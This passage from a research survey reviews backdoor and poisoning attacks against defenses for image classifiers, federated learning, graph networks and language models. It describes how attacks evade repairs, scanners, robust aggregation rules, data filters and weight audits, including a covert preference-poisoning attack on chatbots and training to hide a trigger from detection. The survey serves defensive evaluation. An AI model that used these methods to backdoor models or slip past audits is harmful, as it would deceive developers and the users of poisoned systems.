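The designers usually test their repairs against an attacker who keeps the original trigger and can't change the repaired model. These attacks defeat the repairs only under a stronger threat model, so the claim that the original trigger no longer works still holds. The retraining experiment does refute the claim that the backdoor is gone, more convincingly than the CIFAR-10 results by Zhu and colleagues, because the clean models didn't respond in the same way.

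### Repairing past the nearest solution

Min and colleagues think the repairs stop too early. They took a repaired model and blended its parameters with those of the backdoored original:

(1 − *t*) × (backdoored parameters) + *t* × (repaired parameters).

The blend is the repaired model at *t* = 1 and the backdoored model at *t* = 0. For ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% at some point below *t* = 0.5. For the repair that used the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until *t* fell below 0.2. Ordinary repairs seem to produce the low-ASR model nearest to the backdoored one, so a little retraining can easily undo them.

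The paper's own defense, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), reconstructs the trigger with BTI-DBF and then fine-tunes. At each step, it temporarily moves the parameters toward the backdoored model, calculates the change that would reduce the error there, and applies that change to the repaired model. This moves the repaired model farther from the backdoored one. After retraining, the average attack success rate was about 4.6% on the main CIFAR-10 network and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. These results contradict the paper's claim of an average below 4.5% on all three of its datasets, but PAM still did far better than the older repairs.

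### Spreading a backdoor through the network

Xu and Koffas found that existing backdoors, even ones with invisible triggers or well-hidden latent representations, concentrate in a few highly sensitive neurons. At least one pruning or fine-tuning defense worked against each of the 12 attacks they tested on CIFAR-10.

Their attack, Grond, prevents this concentration. The attacker trains the model and, after every pass over the data, replaces the weights of unusually sensitive neurons with the average for their layer. The backdoor can then persist only if it is spread across the whole network. Grond uses CLP's measure of sensitivity, so the attacker in effect runs part of that defense during training. The trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker adds only to training images from the target class, without changing their correct labels.

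The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Defense | BadNets | Adaptive-Blend | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 71.7% | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| ANP | 1.1% | 67.7% | 94.0% |
| CLP | 49.0% | 99.6% | 87.9% |
| RNP (pruning) | 13.8% | 1.6% | 85.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.0% | 98.7% | 94.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.8% | 22.4% | 80.1% |
| I-BAU | 76.0% | 37.3% | 93.9% |
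| FST | 13.1% | 1.2% | 99.9% |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 13.1% | 7.1% | 99.0% |

The Grond model's clean accuracy stayed between 90% and 94% after every repair. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, Grond's attack success rate after repair was at least 76.9%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, that rate averaged 92.2% after FT-SAM, I-BAU and CLP.

Part of this may again be an ordinary adversarial example. The attacker computes the trigger by searching for a pattern that pushes a clean surrogate model toward the target class, so the pattern might also fool some other clean models. Measuring the trigger's ASR on a model without a backdoor would show how much of the result depends on the backdoor.

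Grond's grade depends on who supplied the model. If the model came from an untrusted supplier, Grond defeats these repairs within the threat model, because the supplier controls training. If the defender trained the model on poisoned data, Grond requires a stronger attacker than that threat model allows. FST belongs in the second group because it was designed mainly against attackers who only poison data.

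FST also failed in the same experiments. Its designers had reported an ASR of 3.1% against the ordinary Blend attack at 5% poison, but Xu and Koffas measured 100%. Xu and Koffas gave FST 1% of the training data instead of 2%, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap, because its designers reported good results with as few as 50 images. The attack's implementation or the defense's settings may have differed. Abad and colleagues have since re-tested repair defenses on larger datasets.

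### Model scanners

Xu and Koffas report that Grond also evades five scanners, which check a finished model for a backdoor without repairing it: Neural Cleanse, Tabor, FeatureRE, Unicorn and BTI-DBF. The attack requires control of training. Customers who scan models from strangers face attackers with that control, so for that use these defeats fall within the threat model. Earlier attacks such as WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a small patch, had already evaded Neural Cleanse. A backdoor that a scanner misses might still be removed by repair, and theorists have studied how to remove backdoors without detecting them.

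### Defenses still standing

None of the attacks above defeated these three defenses, although attacks published elsewhere may have done so:

- **Adversarial training against poison, at its strongest setting.** It resisted an adaptive attack by its own designers and an existing attack in tests by Yang and colleagues. It was less effective against visible triggers.
- **EPIC.** Its designers tested it only against existing attacks, although they described what an adaptive attacker would need to do.
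- **PAM.** It resisted the retraining attack that its designers had built it to withstand. An attacker could try to plant a backdoor that BTI-DBF can't reconstruct accurately, since PAM depends on that reconstruction. Grond may already be such an attack, because it kept an ASR of 99.0% after the BTI-DBF repair.

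## Attacks on defenses for federated and graph learning

In federated learning, the defender never sees the training data. Many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one shared model without sharing their data. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, and the clients train it a little further on their own data. Each client sends back an update, which is the change in the model's parameters, and the server combines the updates to produce the next model.

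A malicious client can poison its own data. It can also send the server any update it likes, which researchers call model poisoning. A client with this ability is more powerful than a poison-only attacker but less powerful than a training-control attacker.

### Rules for combining updates

The simplest way to combine clients' updates is to average them. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) explains that a single malicious client can then move the shared model anywhere by sending a large enough update. In 2017 and 2018, computer scientists proposed replacing the average with several "Byzantine-robust" rules, which are designed to tolerate participants that fail or lie in arbitrary ways. In the table, *m* is the number of clients and *c* is the number of malicious ones.

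| Rule | How the server combines the updates | Malicious clients allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Adds up each update's squared distances to its *m* − *c* − 2 nearest neighbors and keeps only the update with the lowest total | *c* < (*m* − 2)/2 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, drops at least the *c* highest and *c* lowest values and averages the rest | *c* < *m*/2 |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | *c* < *m*/2 |
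| Bulyan | Selects a set of updates with Krum, then applies a version of the trimmed mean | *c* ≤ (*m* − 3)/4 |

These rules came with mathematical guarantees. For the trimmed mean, the final error is at most of the order of

*c*/(*m*√*n*) + 1/√(*mn*),

where *n* is the number of training examples per client. The proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it has the shape of a single bowl, which is not true of neural networks. The formula also leaves out constant factors. An error a hundred times larger would satisfy the same guarantee, so Fang and colleagues argue that it says little about how well a real model will perform.

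### Small shifts that add up

In an invented example, eight honest clients send the values −1, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for one parameter, which average 2. Three malicious clients each send 1,000. The plain average of all eleven values is about 274. The trimmed mean, which drops the three highest and three lowest values, is 3.2, and the median is 3. The malicious clients can therefore still raise the result above the honest average under both rules, though by much less.

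Both rules prevent a very large error, but neither recovers the average of the honest values. The trimmed mean discards all three malicious values and is still wrong, because it also discards three honest values at the other end. If the malicious clients had sent 6 instead of 1,000, both rules would have given the same results, and the malicious values would have looked almost normal. The plain average would then have been about 3.1, slightly more accurate than the trimmed mean. An error of this size matters little in one round, but an attacker can push the model in a harmful direction for hundreds of rounds.

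*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that shifts parameters only slightly, whereas earlier attacks and defenses had assumed that an attacker needs to change some parameters a lot. The malicious clients estimate the average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of each parameter from their own honest updates, then all send *μ* + *zσ*, with *z* between about 0.2 and 1.5. The attacker doesn't need to see other clients' data or know which aggregation rule the server uses.

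They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients whose data came from the same distribution, as the defenses assume. About 20% of the clients were malicious when the goal was to reduce accuracy. For a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of the image, 12 of the 51 were malicious, the most that Bulyan allows.

| Rule | Accuracy lost to the first attack | ASR of the backdoor | Clean accuracy with the backdoor |
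|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

The losses in the second column must be relative, since the model's accuracy was only 59.6% without an attack. The plain average did best because the honest majority diluted the malicious updates, while Krum often used only a single malicious update. Averaging still isn't safe, because with larger shifts the backdoor worked on every triggered image in a test on handwritten digits, and a single client can ruin the average with one huge update.

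### Attacks built for one rule

Fang and colleagues designed attacks for particular rules. In each round, their attacker estimates which way the model's parameters would move without an attack and tries to push them the other way. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the malicious clients send values at or just beyond the edge of the honest range, like the 6 in the example.

Krum keeps only one update, so attacking it requires a different method. The attacker starts with a large step in the wrong direction and shortens it until Krum would select it. The other malicious clients send near copies, which gives the harmful update close neighbors and a low total distance. Koh and colleagues evaded the nearest-neighbor filter with the same kind of clustering.

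The table gives the error of neural networks before and after an attack in which 20 of 100 clients were malicious. The attacker knew the server's rule but saw only the malicious clients' data.

| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 11% → 75% | 6% → 14% | 6% → 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16% → 90% | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| CH-MNIST (tissue samples) | 29% → 73% | 17% → 69% | 17% → 57% |
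| Breast cancer records | 3% → 17% | 2% → 14% | 3% → 17% |

An error of 90% is no better than guessing among ten kinds of clothing. The existing attacks in the comparison, random updates and flipped labels, usually did much less damage, and neither raised Krum's error at all on MNIST.

They also proposed two defenses, adapted from RONI and TRIM, two older filters for training data. The server uses a small validation set to measure how much each client's update harms the model, then drops the most harmful updates before applying a robust rule. In their tests, the better defense sometimes stopped the attack designed for the trimmed mean but did not stop the one designed for Krum.

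In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, turned the search for a harmful update into a simpler problem. Their attacker fixes a harmful direction *p* and sends

(average of the honest updates the attacker knows) + *γp*,

with *γ* as large as possible without the server's rule rejecting the update. Fang and colleagues had stopped at the first value of *γ* that worked. The new attack also tries several directions in a small simulation and uses whichever does the most damage there.

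The next table shows the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when 20% of clients are malicious and can't see the honest clients' updates. AFA discards updates that point in unusual directions. The last row is a combination of the two defenses that Fang and colleagues proposed.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Attack by Baruch and colleagues | Attack by Fang and colleagues | New attack |
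|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 18.1 | 19.8 | 43.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 19.4 | 12.9 | 45.0 |
| Median | 65.5% | 19.7 | 12.6 | 39.1 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 30.0 | 11.8 | 34.6 |
| AFA | 66.8% | 5.5 | 6.1 | 46.8 |
| Loss and error check with trimmed mean | 66.8% | 6.3 | 8.5 | 56.0 |

AFA and the combined check looked strongest against the two older attacks but lost the most accuracy to the new one. Ranking the six rules by their results against existing attacks would have led to the wrong choice for this task. The damage varied between tasks, and the new attack lowered the median's accuracy by only 4.1 points on MNIST and AFA's by only 2.8 points on a dataset of shopping records.

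Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then proposed a defense, divide-and-conquer (DnC). Like Spectral Signatures, it finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates that lie farthest along it. They also designed an adaptive attack against DnC, which did more damage than any other attack they tried. DnC still limited the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.1 points.

In the reported results, DnC lost at most 1.8 points on the shopping records and 1.9 on MNIST, compared with 11.6 and 4.4 for the median rule. AFA, the best older rule, lost at most 3.4 and 2.5 points, so DnC's improvement over it was much smaller.

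### What the attacks refuted

These attacks defeated the rules under the threat models they were designed for. Malicious clients made up 20% to 24% of all clients, within the limits the designers had set, and the designers had assumed that malicious clients could send anything. Uneven data across clients can't explain the failures, because every client's data in the CIFAR-10 experiments came from the same distribution.

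The attacks showed that people were wrong to infer from the theorems that a server using one of these rules could train an accurate model even when a large minority of clients were malicious. The theorems themselves are still valid, because they bound the error only up to constant factors and under assumptions that neural networks don't meet.

Stronger attacks have kept appearing. *PoisonedFL* (2024) points out that earlier attacks coordinate malicious clients within each round but not across rounds. The Trapsetter attack, from *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), reduced accuracy by a further 8% to 10% compared with other leading attacks. *XFED* (2026) attacks Byzantine-robust classifiers with malicious clients that don't collude. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) tests three major categories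 of defense with a backdoor attack that flips the signs of a small share of the model's weights and adjusts the trigger together with the model.

### Would anyone control a fifth of the clients?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known reply to the attack papers and shares its first two authors with one of them. It argues that both attacks and defenses had assumed far too many malicious clients. Two of its four authors worked at Google, which uses federated learning to predict the next word in its Gboard keyboard. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control about 250 million phones.

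They consider 0.01% of devices a realistic upper limit for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device, and 0.1% for data poisoning, which only requires changing the data on it. These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts. An attacker who bought phones would pay about $25 for each and would then have to modify them and keep the malicious software up to date with the app. Someone with access to that many devices could probably make more money by stealing passwords.

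The experiments used realistic shares of compromised clients on three datasets with 1,000 to 34,000 clients. The server selected 25 to 50 clients per round. The attacks included a new one that trains the model to do worse and then scales the resulting update to pass the server's aggregation rule. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point when the server used Multi-krum (a version of Krum that averages several updates), the trimmed mean or norm-bounding.

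Norm-bounding is much simpler than the other two rules. If an update *u* is longer than a limit *τ*, the server multiplies it by *τ*/‖*u*‖ and then averages as usual. This takes about as much computation as plain averaging, whereas the computation for Multi-krum grows with the square of the number of clients. In a longer test with 0.1% malicious clients and 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5% with norm-bounding and did not fall with the other two rules.

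The case for simple defenses is therefore fairly strong, but Shejwalkar and colleagues go further and call even plain averaging highly robust. Their evidence for that claim is weaker. The introduction reports that model poisoning by 0.01% of clients cut accuracy on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, from 83.4% to 73.4%, a loss that would be hard to call robust. The results section puts the loss at about two points.

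Plain averaging also benefits from the small number of clients per round. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients malicious, the server selects a malicious client about once in 200 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that real systems may select up to 5,000 clients per round, in which case about 39% of rounds would include a malicious one. They acknowledge that a single malicious client can stop the model from learning when the server uses plain averaging. They also score each attack by the model's highest accuracy in any round, so a model that learns well and is later ruined still gets a good score. This is reasonable if the server keeps old versions of the model and notices the damage.

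Much of the disagreement is about fake clients. Fang and colleagues point out that an attacker can register large numbers of them, and their attacks begin to work when about 10% to 15% of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a company running federated learning already prevents fake accounts, and that an insider able to take over a tenth of the clients could probably take over the server too. Their assumption seems reasonable for a keyboard app on a billion phones, but less convincing for a small service with open registration.

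They exclude federations of banks or hospitals from the model-poisoning threat because contracts and professional security make it unlikely that an attacker could control a member for long. They also study only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so their results don't show whether norm-bounding stops backdoors like the one Baruch and colleagues planted.

The reply doesn't support the claims made for the older rules, since their designers had said that the rules tolerate a quarter or nearly half of the clients being malicious. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tested 10% malicious clients on FEMNIST, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm-bounding. A server can't rely on the sophisticated rules against many malicious clients, and they may be unnecessary when there are few.

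### How federated defenses and attacks are tested

The attack papers cover only a handful of the many rules in the literature. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, by Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defenses. Their follow-up, *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), argues that subtle mistakes in experiments create a false sense of security. Around 30% of 50 leading defense papers used only MNIST, on which even weak defenses tend to look good, and 40% used simplistic attacks.

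The results of attack papers need checking as well. *BackFed*, a benchmark for federated backdoors on the 2026 program of the AI conference ICLR, reviewed the code that attack designers had released and found bugs in several official implementations that inflated the attacks' reported success, along with inconsistent settings and unrealistic threat models. A defense that seemed to fail against one of those attacks may have done so only because of a bug. The three main attacks on robust rules are less exposed to this problem, because later researchers reimplemented the first two and still measured large losses, though smaller than those from the newest attack.

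### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies linked items, such as research papers that cite each other, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbors. An attacker can therefore change the result by adding or removing links.

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues categorized 49 published defenses in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (NeurIPS 2022) and found that virtually none had been tested against an adaptive attack. Abad and colleagues' figure of 58% for backdoor papers looks high by comparison, though the two surveys may have defined "adaptive" differently.

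They then attacked seven of the 49 defenses, usually choosing the most cited one in each category. They took two from one category and none from adversarial training or from a miscellaneous group of methods, most of which weren't designed as defenses. They chose the seven before running any experiments and reported every result, so the sample wasn't limited to defenses that turned out to be easy to break. They also tuned each defense to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy.

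Many of the defenses rely on a property that distinguishes malicious links from ordinary ones. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes links between items with very different features, because earlier attacks tended to add such links. An attacker who knows this can evade the defense by linking only items that are similar enough. SVD-GCN keeps only the main patterns in the graph, which removes most of the links that ordinary attacks add. Attackers can evade it by adding links to items that already have many, since those links fit the main patterns.

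Each defense faced two kinds of attack. In poisoning, the attacker changes links before training, so the network learns from the altered graph. In a test-time attack, the graph version of an adversarial example, the attacker changes links after training. The table scores each network by how well its accuracy holds up as the attacker changes more links. A score of 0 means the network does no better than a model that ignores the links, and 1 means perfect accuracy. "Old" attacks target an undefended network, and "adaptive" attacks target the defense in that row.

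| Defense | Poisoning, old | Poisoning, adaptive | Test time, old | Test time, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | – | 0.21 | – |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| ProGNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

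These scores are for attacks on the whole test set of Cora ML, a small graph of research papers. All seven defenses beat the undefended network against old poisoning attacks, but none did so by more than a trivial margin against adaptive poisoning. GRAND scored highest under adaptive poisoning, at 0.13. The undefended network scored 0.12, or 0.10 against the poison designed for ProGNN. GNNGuard, which had seemed the best, fell to 0.10. SVD-GCN's accuracy was 24% when 2.5% of the links were changed before training.

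The defenses did somewhat better against test-time attacks, where Soft-Median-GDC scored 0.29 and the undefended network scored 0.21. RGCN and GRAND scored only slightly higher than the undefended network, and ProGNN matched it. SVD-GCN again did worst. Its accuracy was 9% after the attacker changed 5% of the links. The paper's headline figure is that adaptive attacks lower measured robustness by 40% on average, which combines poisoning with test-time attacks.

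The attackers could change only a limited number of links, but they knew everything about the defense, the model and the data. The results therefore count as defeats within the threat model for defenses that were claimed to withstand any attack under such a limit. The experiments used two small graphs because most of the defenses were too slow for larger ones. The study did not test the other 42 defenses. SVD-GCN and Soft-Median-GDC had already been tested against adaptive attacks by their designers, but the new attacks did more damage to both.

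### Why these attacks came quickly

Koh and colleagues attacked several filters for training data in 2018, before any of these studies. But three general attacks on the same few federated rules followed within about two years, and the last was compared with the other two. The graph study tested seven defenses at once. Nobody seems to have studied the reasons for this pattern, though the papers contain some clues.

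Each federated aggregation rule was published with a precise limit on how many malicious clients it could withstand, so an attacker knew what would count as a break. Limits on the number of changed links give attackers on graph defenses a similarly clear target. The limits given for many backdoor defenses are much less precise.

The attacks also took little time or compute to develop. A malicious client can run the server's rule locally to check whether an update would pass, then see the effect in the next round's model. Someone who poisons training data has to predict the outcome of a whole training run. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention one data-poisoning method that took about ten days to compute poison for part of MNIST and still didn't work well against federated learning.

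Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to get a first working attack on the graph defense Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. They could adapt methods developed for adversarial examples, and graph changes optimized as a test-time attack sometimes worked as poison without modification. ProGNN took more effort, including several separate techniques and probably days of computing time. The low effort required may explain why outsiders broke these defenses quickly, but it makes it harder to explain why so few designers had tried the same attacks before publishing.

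## Defenses for language models

The defenses covered so far mostly protect models that choose among fixed labels. A language model writes text, and its fine-tuning data are usually prompts paired with answers. An attacker may want to give it a general disposition, such as fondness for a particular politician, and the model can pick this up from data in which no single answer is wrong. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on backdoors, notes that poison can enter at many stages, including the original training, instruction tuning and training on human feedback.

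A defender can filter the texts, have another model paraphrase them, or audit the model after training.

### A preference hidden in ordinary answers

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) built on subliminal learning, an earlier finding that a model can acquire a trait from text written by a model that has it, even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. That effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different families, which made it less useful to attackers.

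In the new attack, the attackers tell a language model to favor some subject and have it write very short answers to ordinary requests. They discard every answer that seems to refer to the subject. The remaining answers look like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. For example, one poisoned answer explains an API as "A software intermediary."

Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned four models on data meant to favor Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then asked each model for its favorite religion, president, leader or country in 50 different ways. With data written by Google's Gemma-3, the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of answers that named the attacker's subject, averaged 51% over the 16 combinations of model and subject. The attack also worked on OpenAI's models. After training on equally concise clean data, the ASR was below 1%.

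### Eleven defenses, three of them tuned to the attack

The paper reports that the attack survives 11 defenses that act on the data, but one of these is only a control that removes 10% of the examples at random.

Three defenses were tuned to the attack using knowledge that no real defender would have. A word-frequency filter compared the poisoned data with a clean version of the same dataset. A language model, given a full description of the attack, including its subject, judged each example. A classifier was trained on poisoned examples for the same four subjects.

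The other seven defenses were generic. Two were the word-frequency filter and the judge, each without the special knowledge, and a third had another model paraphrase every answer. The remaining four (Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and the older outlier detector Isolation Forest) looked for unusual examples in the output of a general text-embedding model.

The table averages the results over the four subjects. Draganov and colleagues tested five of the defenses only on GPT-4.1 Mini.

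| Defense | Type | ASR, GPT-4.1 Mini | ASR, all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63% | 51% |
| Random removal | Control | 60% | 56% |
| Word frequency | Generic | 63% | 52% |
| Language-model judge | Generic | 54% | 53% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 33% | 36% |
| Activation Clustering | Generic | 50% | – |
| Spectral Signatures | Generic | 63% | – |
| SPECTRE | Generic | 58% | – |
| Isolation Forest | Generic | 57% | – |
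| Word frequency | Tuned | 61% | 53% |
| Language-model judge | Tuned | 50% | 48% |
| Classifier | Tuned | 32% | – |

Paraphrasing roughly halved the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4.1 Mini, though Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. The tuned classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely but left an ASR of 34% to 56% for the other subjects. The abstract's claim that "you cannot filter it out" is therefore too strong, though no defense worked consistently.

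The tuned judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, though both generic filters found all the poison in an older backdoor attack that used an odd trigger word. The attackers had already screened their data with the same language model that the defenders used as a judge and removed whatever it flagged, so the judge's failure is unsurprising.

### What the attacker needed

In these tests the attacker wrote every answer in the fine-tuning set, so the poisoning rate was 100%. Most attacks in the earlier sections poisoned a few percent of the data or less. Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE look for a poisoned minority among clean examples, and here there were none. Their designers never claimed that they could handle that case, so these results are weak evidence of how well the filters work within their threat models.

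The attack became weaker when Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data. Its strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so a defender with enough trusted data could dilute the poison. However, a backdoor version of the attack still worked when half of the data was poisoned, making models favor Catholicism more often when the prompt mentioned Reagan. This version also survived the tuned judge and paraphrasing.

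The poisoned data used in the defense tests also damaged the models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged about 29% after poisoned training and 56% after clean training on data from the same source, while GPT-4.1 averaged 57% and 70%. A developer who knew what score to expect might notice something wrong. But the attack can succeed with less damage. When GPT-4.1 was trained on poisoned data it had written itself, it lost only two or three points on average, and the attack success rate was at least 90% for three of the four subjects.

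### The case for auditing the trained model

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on filtering the data and should also audit models after training. Their own audits only partly support this advice. Asking the models direct questions, such as what their favorite thing was, raised suspicion in 100% of tests on models poisoned by the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. Petri, an automated audit in which one language model interrogates another, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

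Direct questioning did substantially worse on the backdoored models, as expected when the auditor doesn't know the trigger. The argument for audits therefore rests more on the filters' failure than on the audits' success. Draganov and colleagues place more hope in methods that examine a model's internals, such as comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning, but they didn't test any.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

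Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested a method that looks for the trigger in the weights of a fine-tuned model from a stranger, without running the model. The auditor also has the original model it was fine-tuned from and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that original.

In one example, the model answers questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. To respond to those words, some of the matrices that process them must have changed. For each token *k* (a word or piece of a word), the method computes

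*σ*(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W x*(*k*)‖,

where Δ*W* is the change in a weight matrix, *x*(*k*) is the vector that represents the token at that layer of the original model, and the average runs over the matrices that receive this vector. A large *σ* means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.

This score is nearly useless on its own, because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores from two unrelated clean models. The method therefore compares each token with its own usual score:

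*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*),

where *μ*(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation for that token among clean models. It takes each token's highest *z* over the early layers and reports the top-ranked word. For the example above, it correctly returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance, ran it on new triggers, and then played a series of increasingly well-informed attackers.

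| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Made no attempt to hide | 14 of 14 |
| Left some of the scanned layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Also retrained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Disguised those layers with changes of normal size | 6 of 8 |
| Trained faster or slower than usual | 4 of 4 |
| Kept the backdoor out of all scanned layers and disguised them | 0 of 16 |
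| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths |

The last two attackers defeated the method within its threat model. The paper is inconsistent about how often the first of these attacks loses the backdoor. Its conclusion says this happened about half the time, but that was true of only one of two disguises. The other disguise left all eight backdoors fully working, so an attacker can choose that one.

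With the last attack, too, the trigger still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. In all eight of these models the trigger still ranked first at some layer, but another token scored higher elsewhere. Reporting one candidate for each place scanned would have found the trigger, although Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms that would cause on clean models. An attempt to correct for noisy layers reduced recovery on ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8.

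The successes are also limited in scope. The models in the main experiments had at most half a billion parameters, and all learned the same artificial task. Restoring the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the method finds a trace of the backdoor rather than the part that makes it work.

### A filter and an audit for summarization models

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, also tested their own defenses against adaptive attacks, though less demanding ones. They studied models that summarize documents. The poisoned summaries reverse the document's sentiment, add abusive language, change facts or portray social groups unfairly. A model trained on these summaries misbehaves on ordinary documents, without a trigger.

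Their first defense estimates how much each training example influences the model's errors on clean documents. It flags the 20% with the most influence, checks them for signs of the four kinds of poison, and makes the model unlearn any that show those signs.

The second defense needs only the trained model. It makes small edits to a document's opening sentences that preserve their meaning, and measures how much more often the model leaves those sentences out of its summary:

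score = (omission rate with edits − omission rate without edits) / (omission rate without edits).

If a model normally omits 5% of opening sentences and 45% after the edits, its score is 8. Clean models averaged 3.0, and the defense flags any model that scores at least 7.5.

One adaptive attack spread the poison over examples with high, medium and low influence, so that less of it would be among the suspected examples. The first defense's recall, presumably the share of poisoned examples it finds, fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The second defense still detected the poisoned models, with an average score of 8.1, compared with 8.5 for the ordinary attack.

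The real drop in recall may have been larger. In an ordinary test on BART, one of the nine models, 86% of the sentiment poison was among the suspects, yet the reported recall was 93%. The filter checks only the suspects, so the recall figures probably leave out poison that the first step missed. If so, the filter found about 80% of all the poison in that test. It may have found far less than 73.8% in the adaptive test, where the attack was designed to keep much of the poison out of the suspect group.

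The second defense faced an easier test. One supposed adaptive attack moved the edits from the beginning of the document to the middle and end, but the defender chooses where to make those edits. No attacker trained a model to keep its score low, the strategy that defeated Khilar's method with no trade-off. The score of 8.1 was slightly above the threshold, so a modest reduction might have brought it below. The introduction also describes four adaptive strategies, while the results section reports three, with higher recovery rates.

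Khilar's paper is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the defense, because Khilar keeps testing until an attack succeeds and explains why it does. Designers of image defenses seldom publish such a result from their own tests. Thota and Nilizadeh show that their defenses withstand some changes in the poison, but do not show what an attacker could do by optimizing directly against the scores.

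### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers have broken published defenses for language models, at least for models that classify text. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) examined three detectors that had done well on models from a TrojAI competition. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a trigger that would change the model's answers. The third, a meta classifier, learns to recognize backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On the competition's models, PICCOLO identified 81% of the backdoors, and DBS and the meta classifier each identified 69%.

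Yan and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was too easy because its creators had planted the backdoors with standard training settings. An attacker can spend more time on training, or accept a slightly weaker backdoor, if that helps the backdoor escape detection. The team therefore planted backdoors with unusually light or heavy training, using two datasets and three kinds of trigger.

Each change made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On a hate-speech dataset, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO found almost none of the backdoors on a film-review dataset even with standard training.

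Heavy training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger and not to similar inputs, so a search that works by gradual improvement has nothing to guide it. It also changes the weights far more than in the models used to train the meta classifier. Light training leaves the model less certain even when the trigger is present, so a detector may find the trigger but fail to flag it.

Like the attacks on scanners for image models, these attacks defeat the detectors within their threat model. The results come from one fairly small model, RoBERTa-base, and don't show how the detectors would do on a modern chatbot. Yan and colleagues suggest training the meta classifier on a wider range of backdoored models, which might restore some of its accuracy.

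BackdoorLLM was one of the first benchmarks for backdoors in larger models that generate text. According to the TrojAI report, it provides a standard way to train and test models with backdoors planted through poisoned data, altered weights, manipulated internal activations or misleading chains of reasoning. Its results suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable to some of these attacks.

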